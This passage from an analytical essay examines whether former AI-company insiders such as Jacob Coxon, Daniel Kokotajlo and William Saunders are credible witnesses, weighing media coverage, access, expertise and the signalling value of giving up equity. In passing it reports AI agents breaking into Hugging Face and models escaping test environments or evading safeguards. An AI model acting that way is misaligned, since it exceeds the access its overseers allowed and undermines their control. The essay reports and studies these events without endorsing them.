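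In Fortune (2026) on 10 September, Emily Forlini sharply criticised the posts because Coxon had offered no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. She cited the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who had accused him of "vagueposting". The criticism is fair as a description of the evidence but less fair to Coxon, who had not claimed to be exposing a particular misdeed. Forlini also wrote that he suggested no new legislation. Although he did not propose a bill, he wrote in his sixth post that preventing a global race may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which is more of a proposal than she acknowledged.

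### How Coxon's statement became news

Coxon gave the *Journal* an exclusive interview before he posted anything. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that sceptics worked out that the newspaper's article appeared 18 minutes before the posts. Coxon was free of Anthropic's press office, but he did some of a press office's work himself by choosing a newspaper and a time. Critics soon cited this, along with his earlier affiliations, as evidence of a campaign. Ough (2026) reported in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called it a "psy op".

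Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, gave a more ordinary explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He supposed that Coxon had told AI safety groups about his plan and asked them to spread the word, which is normal for anyone with an announcement. He saw "opportunistic media coordination" but no mass political campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast happened to come out the same day, which made the publicity look better organised than Lambert thought it was.

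Coxon said more in the interview than in his posts. He told the *Journal* that colleagues now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the period leading up to self-improving AI, and that Anthropic's staff discussed their models' powerful abilities in a Slack channel. He said he had found the company's safety efforts earnest. He also made a much bolder forecast, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". The newspaper's readers therefore got a more favorable view of Anthropic and a more frightening date than readers of his posts.

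Far more people saw the posts, which "reached more than 100 million people overnight", according to the Associated Press. By 13 September, paddo put the count for the opening post at 169 million. For earlier resignations, Lichtenberg gives figures of 6.1 million views for Leike and about 1 million for Sharma.

The "100 million people" is a small exaggeration, because X counts views, and a person who sees the same post twice can add two to the total. Most of those views were also of the opening post alone. When Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced the third post, about what AI's builders believe, that post had 24.1 million views, while the opening post had well over 100 million. Most of the audience therefore saw him announce that he had quit and accuse two companies, but did not see his account of why people who fear AI keep building it.

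Senator Bernie Sanders wrote the next day that the "very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future. According to the Associated Press, he promised to introduce a bill soon that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The *Journal* had reported a day earlier that he and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a bill the previous week. The accounts conflict, but in both, Sanders had settled on his policy before Coxon resigned, and Coxon gave him a quotation to support it. "Admit" also overstated the posts, because at that point one man was reporting his colleagues' beliefs, although two serving Anthropic employees had quickly agreed with him.

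Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", dozens of members of Congress were demanding action, and Andy Burnham had addressed AI's "risks to national security" at Prime Minister's Questions in London. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor's entry on the resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has a summary written by AI.

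Coxon gave interviews to Axios, *Wired* and *Time* within days. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. He told *Time* that anyone who thought him a "doomer" need only read the chief executives' public statements. If the executives had already said the same things, his resignation gave reporters an occasion to repeat them, quoting someone with less reason to tone them down.

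### Why this resignation spread

Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. People inside the AI safety community had been issuing them for years, but they drew little attention elsewhere. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the company's AI made a breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, people outside the industry began to think that AI might concern them. When one more researcher then quit over safety, an unremarkable event in itself, the news spread widely. In Lambert's account, it spread because fear makes for a simple story that people find hard to ignore.

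Lambert is a good source on this point because he doesn't share Coxon's fears. He takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously but thinks the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. He still regards Coxon as sincere. When *Wired* asked Coxon, he gave much the same explanation, saying it was "basically a question of timing" and pointing to recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments.

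Lichtenberg adds another cause, opposition to data centres, which has little to do with extinction. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. People already angry about electricity bills may have been readier to believe the worst of the companies, but this is a guess about motives that surveys about data centres can't confirm.

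Others thought the replies from Anthropic staff mattered more than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalled hearing similar claims from a former OpenAI engineer in 2023 and found the replies more shocking, above all Evan Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also said Hubinger had made the warning "vastly more explosive". Paddo argued that staff had stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time current employees confirmed what Coxon had written.

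Timing explains fairly well why Leike's and Sharma's resignations had less effect, since both came before the Hugging Face break-in. It doesn't explain the muted response to the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI development, which Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki signed and which came out after the escape had made the news. The letter was more significant than one resignation but had far less effect. Perhaps the public wasn't yet ready to respond, but it seems at least as likely that people respond more to one named person who has just given something up than to a carefully worded letter with more than a thousand signatures.

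Nobody can separate these causes using a single case. Once a post starts to spread, more people share it and more reporters cover it because it is spreading. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term "availability cascade" for the way a claim becomes more plausible to people because they keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so Coxon's audience, 28 times the size of Leike's, is no reason to believe him more than Leike, whose statement contained a better lead.

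Some of the reporters noticed this. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, published in *Fortune*'s newsletter, Garfinkle (2026) described a "nagging sense" of having heard it all before and concluded that only the public's fear was new.

### How long Coxon worked at each company

*Fortune* ran an Associated Press story under a headline describing Coxon as quitting in alarm "at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent those years at two companies. MPR News published the same agency's report without the headline error, as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A day earlier, Fortune (2026) had correctly described his three years of research in its own article as "first at OpenAI and more recently at Anthropic".

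Coxon wrote that he had spent "the last three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which a hurried editor could misread as three years at each.

Gizmodo, citing *Business Insider*, reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o there, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his equity would have vested, so he probably started there around early May. If the three years are exact, he had spent roughly two years and eight months at OpenAI.

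Some accounts say Coxon spent even less time at Anthropic. Paddo, citing the *Daily Caller*, says he joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most, but says in the same passage that he stayed four months. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, cites a post on X for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)". Four months is the best figure because it comes from Coxon himself and fits what he said about his equity. Anthropic could settle the matter by giving his start date.

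By these figures, Coxon had worked at OpenAI about eight times as long as at Anthropic, but most headlines linked him only to Anthropic. *Axios* called him an "Anthropic whistleblower" and *The Information* called him an "Anthropic Doomsayer". Anthropic was the more newsworthy employer because he had just left it, and because it markets itself as the careful company and was about to go public. But the headlines encouraged readers to treat his statement mainly as evidence about the company he knew less well.

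The headlines also implied eyewitness testimony. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* uses the same verb as *Fortune*'s headline, and the *Axios* interview ends by placing Coxon among people warning that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it". But most of what he had told *Axios* about Anthropic was worry about the future, not something he had seen.

Some reports also changed Coxon's words slightly. *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, misquotes "gambling" as "playing" in its headline and opening sentence, though it quotes him correctly further down. That error is harmless, but The Washington Times (2026) made a worse one when it reported that Coxon said the technology was "gambling with our lives". He had said it of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the difference matters because lawmakers can question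 a company about the risks it takes.

Reporters can also misstate how an employee left. Garfinkle compared Coxon to Blake Lemoine and wrote that Lemoine had "resigned" from Google in 2022 after claiming that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient, but Google had dismissed him.

*Fortune*'s headline would have led a council member preparing for the October hearing to expect three years of observations about Anthropic from Coxon, but asking him about OpenAI would have been a better use of his time.

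## Access: what an insider is placed to know

Lawmakers who call former employees assume that insiders know what outsiders cannot. How true this is depends on the kind of claim and on where in the company the person worked and when. Jacob Coxon, for example, spent only about four months at Anthropic, training models, so he could say little about its safety work from experience.

William Saunders's 2024 Senate testimony contains all three kinds of claim. His observation was that weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal GPT-4. He could know this because he worked on OpenAI's systems and could see what his own account could access, while an outsider could only have guessed. But he was better placed to know what he could access than what hundreds of his colleagues could.

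In his appraisal, Saunders wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Here too, an employee has some advantage, because he may have heard managers' reasons and seen whether one rushed launch was an exception. But an appraisal also needs a standard, which a job at a single company doesn't provide. To say that OpenAI tested too little, Saunders had to judge how much testing was enough, and an outside specialist with the same records might have judged that better. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power is unusual because OpenAI had set the standard itself, by promising his team a fifth of the computing power it had.

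Saunders also forecast that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He cited OpenAI's o1 model, which had reached gold-medal level in an international programming competition for which its predecessor would not have qualified. OpenAI had announced this a few days before the hearing, about seven months after he left. He appreciated the result partly because he had trained for the same competition in high school. Anyone who read the announcement had the same evidence, so it is hard to see what his time at OpenAI added to the forecast.

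### Witnesses and experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who cannot judge a technical question directly can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He compared this with the problem of a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. An expert in Goldman's sense must have a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions with them, which is much more than an eyewitness needs.

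A tester who says that management allowed nine days for testing is speaking as a witness, and a staff list and a calendar would show whether the tester was in a position to know. Those records don't help if the same person predicts that AI will escape human control, because that prediction requires expertise. A professor who has studied the control of AI for twenty years may have that expertise but not know what OpenAI did last spring.

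Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts: the arguments each gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually can't assess the technical steps in an argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treats this as a useful but uncertain sign, since a well-coached speaker can look better informed than he is. The comparison also requires that the two sides be able to answer each other, which Sam Altman and his critics could not do in the Senate.

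Having worked at a frontier AI company is a credential, because people who understand machine learning thought the person good enough to hire. But they were mostly judging the person's ability to build or test models rather than to estimate the chance of human extinction, and it isn't clear who could certify that second ability.

Agreement between experts is easy to overrate, and Goldman uses probability to show why. Suppose that X and Y, two employees, both believe a hypothesis H, that their company rushed a safety test. The strength of X's belief as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the belief is if H is true than if H is false:

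P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)

When a listener learns that Y agrees, the listener should multiply this by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

If Y tends to trust X, Y might have an 80% chance of agreeing with X whether or not the company rushed the test. The second ratio is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y read the test logs and had an 80% chance of agreeing if X was right but only a 20% chance if X was wrong, the ratio is 4. Y's agreement is stronger evidence in the second case because Y could have caught a mistake by X, even if Y is no more honest or intelligent than in the first.

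Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an expert's claim while only experts understand it, but some claims become easy to check later. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people in 2000 could not have said whether it was right, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up. Many forecasts of AI progress become checkable in this way within a year or two, but a forecast of human extinction can't be confirmed, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true.

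### One team, for a limited time

An employee doesn't see the whole company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former OpenAI employee who found information about safety procedures "very siloed" and "could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had done it. By this account, working at OpenAI was not enough to know whether it had kept its safety promises, which is what senators most want insiders to tell them.

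OpenAI also restricts information on purpose. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by The Decoder, employees can access only the projects they are cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing o1, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting separates even senior staff from one another. A safety researcher outside the o1 group could have worked at OpenAI throughout that time and known nothing about how the company tested the model.

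Fear of theft reportedly prompted the tighter rules, after accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to build its own. The rules are close to what Saunders wanted, but restricting access to prevent theft also leaves fewer employees able to testify later about any one project.

Dividing work into compartments also weakens reassuring testimony. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he worked on pretraining, which comes before most safety testing, so he might well have missed a compromise if there had been one. The same assurance would be much stronger evidence from someone who helped decide whether models were ready for release.

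Directors see more of the company than most staff do, but less directly. In 2026, Helen Toner testified by video in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She said that one starting point for the board's decision to remove Altman was Ilya Sutskever confiding his concerns (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever, who was a director and the chief scientist, later sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that the memo's screenshots about a dispute between Altman and another executive, Jason Kwon, had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not spoken to Kwon. The memo's information about that dispute had therefore passed through at least two people before it reached the independent directors.

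Toner also testified to Altman's "resistance of board oversight", which a director would experience firsthand. A lawmaker should give her more weight on how Altman treated the board than on how engineers tested a model.

An insider's knowledge also goes out of date, and quickly at these companies. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025. According to Gizmodo, the company grew during that time from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000, which put him among the 30% who had been there longest. A year was still enough to learn a good deal. The blogger Willison (2025) found French-Owen's account full of details about the company's culture that he had not seen elsewhere.

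Safety staff have changed quickly too. In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee that included five senior technical employees. Obsolete found that by the following spring, only two still had the same or similar jobs at the company. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had also lost two heads in under a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded Preparedness in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo left in early 2024, so they could not settle that dispute from experience.

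Some claims by former employees become outdated much more easily than others. If it was true that engineers could have stolen GPT-4 in 2023, later changes at the company don't make that claim false. The claim that "OpenAI has poor security" needs a date, because a former employee who uses the present tense is often extrapolating from what they knew when they left.

### Firsthand and secondhand reports

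Insiders also pass on what colleagues have told them. Kokotajlo's 2024 complaint about Bing, for instance, concerned what "some employees believed". Research on corporate hotlines gives a reason to hesitate before discounting such claims as hearsay, though many listeners would do so.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines on which employees report misconduct to their employers. Most of the reports (54.9%) concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, while only 0.7% concerned accounting. The researchers could see how the reporter had learned of the problem and what management concluded, but not what the reporter had written.

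In a separate paper, they compared firsthand and secondhand reports from 2004 to 2017. Welch, writing in the business magazine CFO, defined a firsthand reporter as someone who took part in the conduct or observed it, and a secondhand reporter as someone who heard about it, overheard it or came across a document by accident. Among reports whose source the researchers could identify, 44.3% came from people directly involved, 20.6% from witnesses and just under 15% from secondhand reporters.

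Management was 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones, according to the professors' own summary, *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). The abstract of *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) gives a considerably larger difference, "nearly twice as likely".

Stubben and Welch think people make more trivial complaints on their own behalf. An employee may report a colleague for moving his stapler, but would rarely report someone for moving a coworker's. People with firsthand knowledge of serious misconduct may also stay silent because they took part in it. Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) notes that secondhand reports concerned accounting and business integrity more often than firsthand ones did.

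The study compares different reports about different events, and people had decided which reports were worth making, so it does not show that hearsay is more accurate than direct observation. Welch himself accepts, in Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*, that someone closer to an event generally gives a better account of it.

"Substantiated" also means that the employer's managers upheld the complaint, and managers can be wrong. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, ran experiments to explain why secondhand reports are substantiated more often. They found that managers suspected firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest and assumed that people pass on only legitimate concerns. Part of the difference may therefore lie in what managers believe. Still, some evidence suggests that the secondhand reports were informative.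 Companies that received more of them from employees faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements the following year, and Welch found no such pattern for firsthand reports. This is only a correlation, and companies where people speak up may be better run in other ways.

A manager who receives a hotline report can open the files and question people, but a newspaper reader can't, and a secondhand claim may have lost its qualifications before it reaches the newspaper. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) proposes, based on online experiments, that word of mouth tends to preserve a claim but lose information about its reliability. "One tester thought the schedule might be too short" can easily become "they rushed the tests". Secondhand claims from AI insiders are good reasons to investigate, and a committee with subpoena power would be foolish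 to ignore them, but they are much weaker reasons for the public to conclude that something happened.

### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of catastrophe

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who considers Coxon sincere, thinks working at a frontier company can make a person's forecasts worse. He writes that many employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch, and that people at the companies work with "a religious energy" that distorts their understanding of technical progress. He bases this on his own dealings with them and the agreement of friends who work elsewhere. That is weak evidence for a claim about thousands of people, though he may still be right about the atmosphere.

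Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, has better evidence on the forecasts themselves. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

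The forecasts were wrong by wide margins. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

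So if working inside AI companies distorts forecasts of progress, that distortion has recently caused smaller errors than outsiders' caution has. But Todd's results don't show that insiders forecast better because of their access. His "AI experts" are not the same group as frontier company employees, and most of the researchers in the 2024 survey had probably never seen an unreleased model. Company leaders have seen such models, but they also decide what their companies will build, so some of their forecasts are partly plans. Todd made better forecasts than most without running an AI company. He attributes his errors to misreading trends and says he had corrected them by the end of 2025.

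There is also a risk of mistaking optimism for insight, because someone who always predicts rapid progress will look wise during 18 months of it. Lambert concedes that many insiders "have been right again and again" about what AI would be able to do, but denies that this makes them right about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. He thinks they underestimate how much human decisions and competition for resources within a company will slow it down. Employees have useful evidence on this because they can see how much of the work AI already does. A listener can accept these observations without accepting an employee's prediction of where the trend leads.

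Predicting an AI catastrophe requires more than predicting AI progress. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 90% chance that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything by 2030. One thinks such systems would then have a 50% chance of causing human extinction, and the other thinks 1%. Their overall estimates are 45% and 0.9%, yet they would make identical predictions about mathematics tests, revenue and programming. Even if all those predictions came true, they would not show which researcher was right about extinction.

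The two researchers disagree about whether developers can control very capable systems, and whether people would notice a failure in time to stop it. An employee may have seen something relevant, such as a model evading its safeguards or a team missing a dangerous ability. But Anthropic and other companies have also hired people who already feared AI, and a forecast formed before taking the job isn't based on inside knowledge. A council member who hears a former employee put the chance of disaster at one in three could ask what the employee's estimate was before joining, and what happened at work to change it.

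## Cost: what speaking out shows about sincerity

An employee who saw how a company tested its models can still lie about it, so listeners look for signs of sincerity, and many look for sacrifice. When Jacob Coxon revealed that he had left Anthropic before receiving any of its shares, NDTV commented that most people who raise alarms about an employer "wait until their money is safe first", and that Coxon had not.

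The argument has two steps. First, people rarely give up money or a career to say something they don't believe, so those who do are probably sincere. Second, because they are sincere and know the company, what they say is probably true. The first step can be good, depending on how much money is at stake, but the second is much weaker.

### A signalling model

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence analyzed how job applicants use education to show employers that they are able. Even a degree that teaches nothing useful can show ability if able people find it easier to get than others do. Getting the degree is then a costly signal, an act that shows a person has some quality because someone without that quality would not find the act worthwhile.

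Suppose that two people leave the same AI company, and each could publicly accuse it of recklessness. One believes the accusation. The other doesn't, but would enjoy embarrassing a former boss. Four amounts matter, all in dollars:

- K is what speaking costs, in lost equity, job offers and legal fees.
- R is the value of later rewards open to both of them, such as fame, grants or a book contract.
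- g is what the insincere person would gain apart from those rewards, here the pleasure of revenge.
- s is the most that the sincere person would pay to get the warning out.

The net cost of speaking out is N = K − R, the cost K minus the benefits R. Speaking out distinguishes a sincere person from an insincere one only if g < N < s, where g is what revenge is worth to the insincere person and s is the most the sincere person would pay to speak. If, for example, g is $200,000 and s is $1.5 million, the net cost must fall between those amounts.

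| Cost (K) | Rewards (R) | Net cost (N) | Who speaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | Only the sincere person |
| $1,000,000 | $850,000 | $150,000 | Both |
| $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,900,000 | Neither |

A listener can infer sincerity from speech only in the first case. In the third, the company has made the consequences of speaking so severe that even someone with a real warning keeps quiet, so silence doesn't show that there is nothing to warn about.

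Real people vary more than this, and speaking out never perfectly separates the sincere from the insincere. Suppose 1,000 employees leave and half of them believe the accusation. If they stand to lose a lot by speaking, perhaps 20% of the believers and 1% of the others speak, which makes 100 sincere speakers and five insincere ones. The likelihood ratio is 20, and a listener can be about 95% confident that a speaker is sincere. If rewards for speaking then grow until 60% of the believers and 30% of the others speak, the public hears 300 sincere people and 150 insincere ones, and its confidence in each speaker falls to 67%.

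### What Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million, which was the vast majority of his net worth, according to a *New York Times* story republished in the NZ Herald. *Time*'s estimate was slightly higher.

Kokotajlo gave a more exact share in a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, writing that the equity was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. He clarified to another user that this net worth included the equity, so giving it up left the family with the other 15%. With the equity valued at $1.7 million, this implies that the family had about $2 million with it and $300,000 without it.

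Daniel Kokotajlo seems to have lost nothing in the end. The Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* says he confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman as writing that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so.

His refusal to sign is still evidence of sincerity even though he kept the money, because he risked losing it when he refused. He may have doubted that OpenAI would carry out the threat, and one LessWrong user thought it would probably fail in court. But even if he saw only a 10% chance of losing the equity, his expected loss was $170,000, more than half of what his family would have had left without it. Someone who only wanted to make trouble would probably have signed. He also wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention",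 which is weak evidence that he was not seeking fame, since anyone could say that.

Kokotajlo said he refused because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he cared about that freedom, but much weaker evidence that he was sincere in any particular criticism he made afterwards. When he testified in New York in 2026, for example, he was not putting that $1.7 million at risk again.

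People nevertheless treat his refusal as a reason to trust him in general. Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* introduces him as someone who resigned, "risking millions in equity to speak out about AI safety". "Risking" is accurate and "millions" is a slight exaggeration, but the introduction omits that he kept the equity.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before any of their stock vests. He left two months short of that, so he lost whatever would have vested then. He gave no figure, but stock pay at OpenAI averages about $1.5 million per employee, according to Fortune (2026). If Coxon's grant had been worth that much a year, six months of it would have come to $750,000, though the real grant may have been much larger or smaller.

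The same exit would have cost him less at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), OpenAI shortened its waiting period from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the requirement. A researcher who left OpenAI after four months in 2026 would presumably have kept some shares. That researcher might have been just as sincere, but reporters would have had no sacrifice to put in the headline.

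Coxon's loss also came from quitting early, not from what he posted. He would have lost the same equity if he had left that day without posting anything. The loss shows only that he did not want to spend two more months at Anthropic. That fits the reasons he gave, but it would also fit others, such as disliking the job.

The posts themselves probably lost him future work. According to Stanciuc, he said he was leaving the industry altogether. For a 27-year-old who had trained models at two frontier companies, future work in the industry could easily be worth more than six months of shares. Outsiders can also check this loss later by seeing whether he goes back.

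Coxon may not think he gave up so much. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he told technically minded students at Stanford University on 9 November that they had about a year to contribute at the frontier companies before AI took over the work of improving itself. Someone who believes this expects the career he is leaving to be short, and someone who fears extinction by 2030 has little use for a long-term investment. People who hold these beliefs therefore give up less by quitting than people who merely profess them. Spence's model depends on this kind of difference, so the difference strengthens the case that Coxon is sincere.

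When Coxon brought up the equity himself, he drew a narrower conclusion than the press did, telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Some sceptics think that AI researchers exaggerate the technology's power to raise the price of their own shares. Coxon left without any Anthropic shares, which answers that suspicion as it applies to Anthropic, whatever the shares were worth. But he still has equity in OpenAI, and owning no shares does little to make someone more credible. Altman owns no equity in OpenAI, according to Fortune, and his critics don't usually believe him more because of it.

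### Later rewards and existing wealth

Speaking out can benefit the person who does it. Since resigning, Coxon has given interviews to several national publications, testified in New York and spoken to about 200 people at Stanford. Kokotajlo leads a research organisation and appears on popular podcasts. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, published a memoir in 2023.

None of this shows that they spoke for a reward. The R in the model is what a person expects beforehand, and Coxon could not have expected an audience so much larger than earlier resignations had drawn. He did expect some attention, since he had arranged a newspaper interview. But he seems to have wanted influence more than celebrity, because he complained to the Stanford audience that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind". A researcher who quits next year will have seen Coxon's success, and so will have more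 reason to hope for fame than he did.

Some rewards are deliberate. In the LessWrong discussion, simeon_c proposed that funders of AI safety work give Kokotajlo money or recognition, partly to encourage others to refuse such agreements. Another user argued that signing one with a major AI company, especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably disqualify a person from leading an AI safety organisation. Where people hold these views, refusing to sign can help a career. Kokotajlo had already refused before these proposals were made, so they can't have been his reason, but they could influence others who are deciding whether to sign.

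Rewards of this kind make each speaker's sacrifice less informative, but they also let people speak who could not otherwise afford to. In the earlier example, they raised the number of sincere speakers from 100 to 300. Whether the rewards are worthwhile depends on whether anybody checks what the speakers say. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. It can tolerate some tips from people who only want the money, because it investigates before it pays. A newspaper reader who has only the speaker's word is less able to tell whether a claim is true.

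Wealth matters too, since a given loss hurts a rich person less. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that halving a fortune hurts equally whatever its size. On that assumption, losing $1.7 million of a $2 million fortune, as Kokotajlo's family might have, lowers satisfaction by ln(2/0.3), or about 1.9. For a colleague with $20 million, the same loss lowers it by ln(20/18.3), or about 0.09. Kokotajlo's sacrifice would have been about 21 times as great.

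With stock pay averaging $1.5 million, staff who stay for a few years can leave rich. Axios observed that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their stock. They gave up future pay, but so does everyone who quits, including people who join a competitor. Listeners therefore can't infer much about their sincerity from what they gave up. That is no reason to think they are insincere, and rich people also have less need for the money from a book contract.

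### Why people believe speakers who argue against their own interest

Psychologists have tested how listeners respond to such speakers. For *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students what looked like a newspaper interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued for giving the authorities either more or less power to deal with criminals. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have benefited him. When he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, and the students found him more credible.

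In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a speech that took a strongly environmentalist position in a dispute over a company's pollution of a river. Beforehand, some students learned that the speaker had a background in business or in environmental causes, and others learned that he was addressing a business or an environmentalist audience. The speech changed opinions more when it contradicted the students' expectations, for example when a speaker with business ties attacked the company. The students also thought such a speaker less biased.

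Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. Knowledge bias means that the speaker's background has slanted his view of the facts. Reporting bias means that he is unwilling to say what he really thinks, perhaps because his audience would dislike it. Students in their study judged a speaker less sincere when he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear.

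A costly resignation is good evidence against reporting bias, but it does little to rule out knowledge bias. Someone who feared human extinction before joining a company, and then worked for years among people with the same fear, may honestly report a slanted view.

Neither experiment tested whether the students were right to be persuaded, because they had no way to find out who was correct. The results show that people tend to believe speakers who argue against their own interest, and a dishonest speaker can exploit this by pretending to do so. The effect also depends on surprise, so people who already expect former employees to attack their old companies should be less impressed when one does. This may help explain why Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon had such an effect, since he agreed with the critic while still working for Anthropic.

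### Sincerity and accuracy

A listener may be certain that a speaker is sincere and still have little evidence that she is right. Suppose a former tester says her company was reckless, and the listener is certain she believes it. Suppose also that 60% of people in her job would come to believe this if it were true, and 40% would if it were false, because they see only part of the company and talk mostly to one another. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so a listener who began at 50% should move to 60%. Learning that she gave up $10 million should not move the listener further, because her sincerity was never in doubt. To get past 60%, the listener needs to know what she saw.

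Forecasts show most clearly that a sacrifice can be evidence of sincerity without being evidence that someone is right. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. He plainly believed it. Coxon and Kokotajlo have far better reasons for their fears than Fitzpatrick had, but a listener can learn that only by examining the reasons, not by comparing what each man gave up.

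The better-informed critics of people who speak out don't dispute their sincerity. Evidence of sacrifice is a fair reply to Elon Musk's "psy op" remark, but Nathan Lambert already accepts that Coxon is sincere, so a larger sacrifice would give him no reason to change his mind about extinction.

### Statements against interest in court

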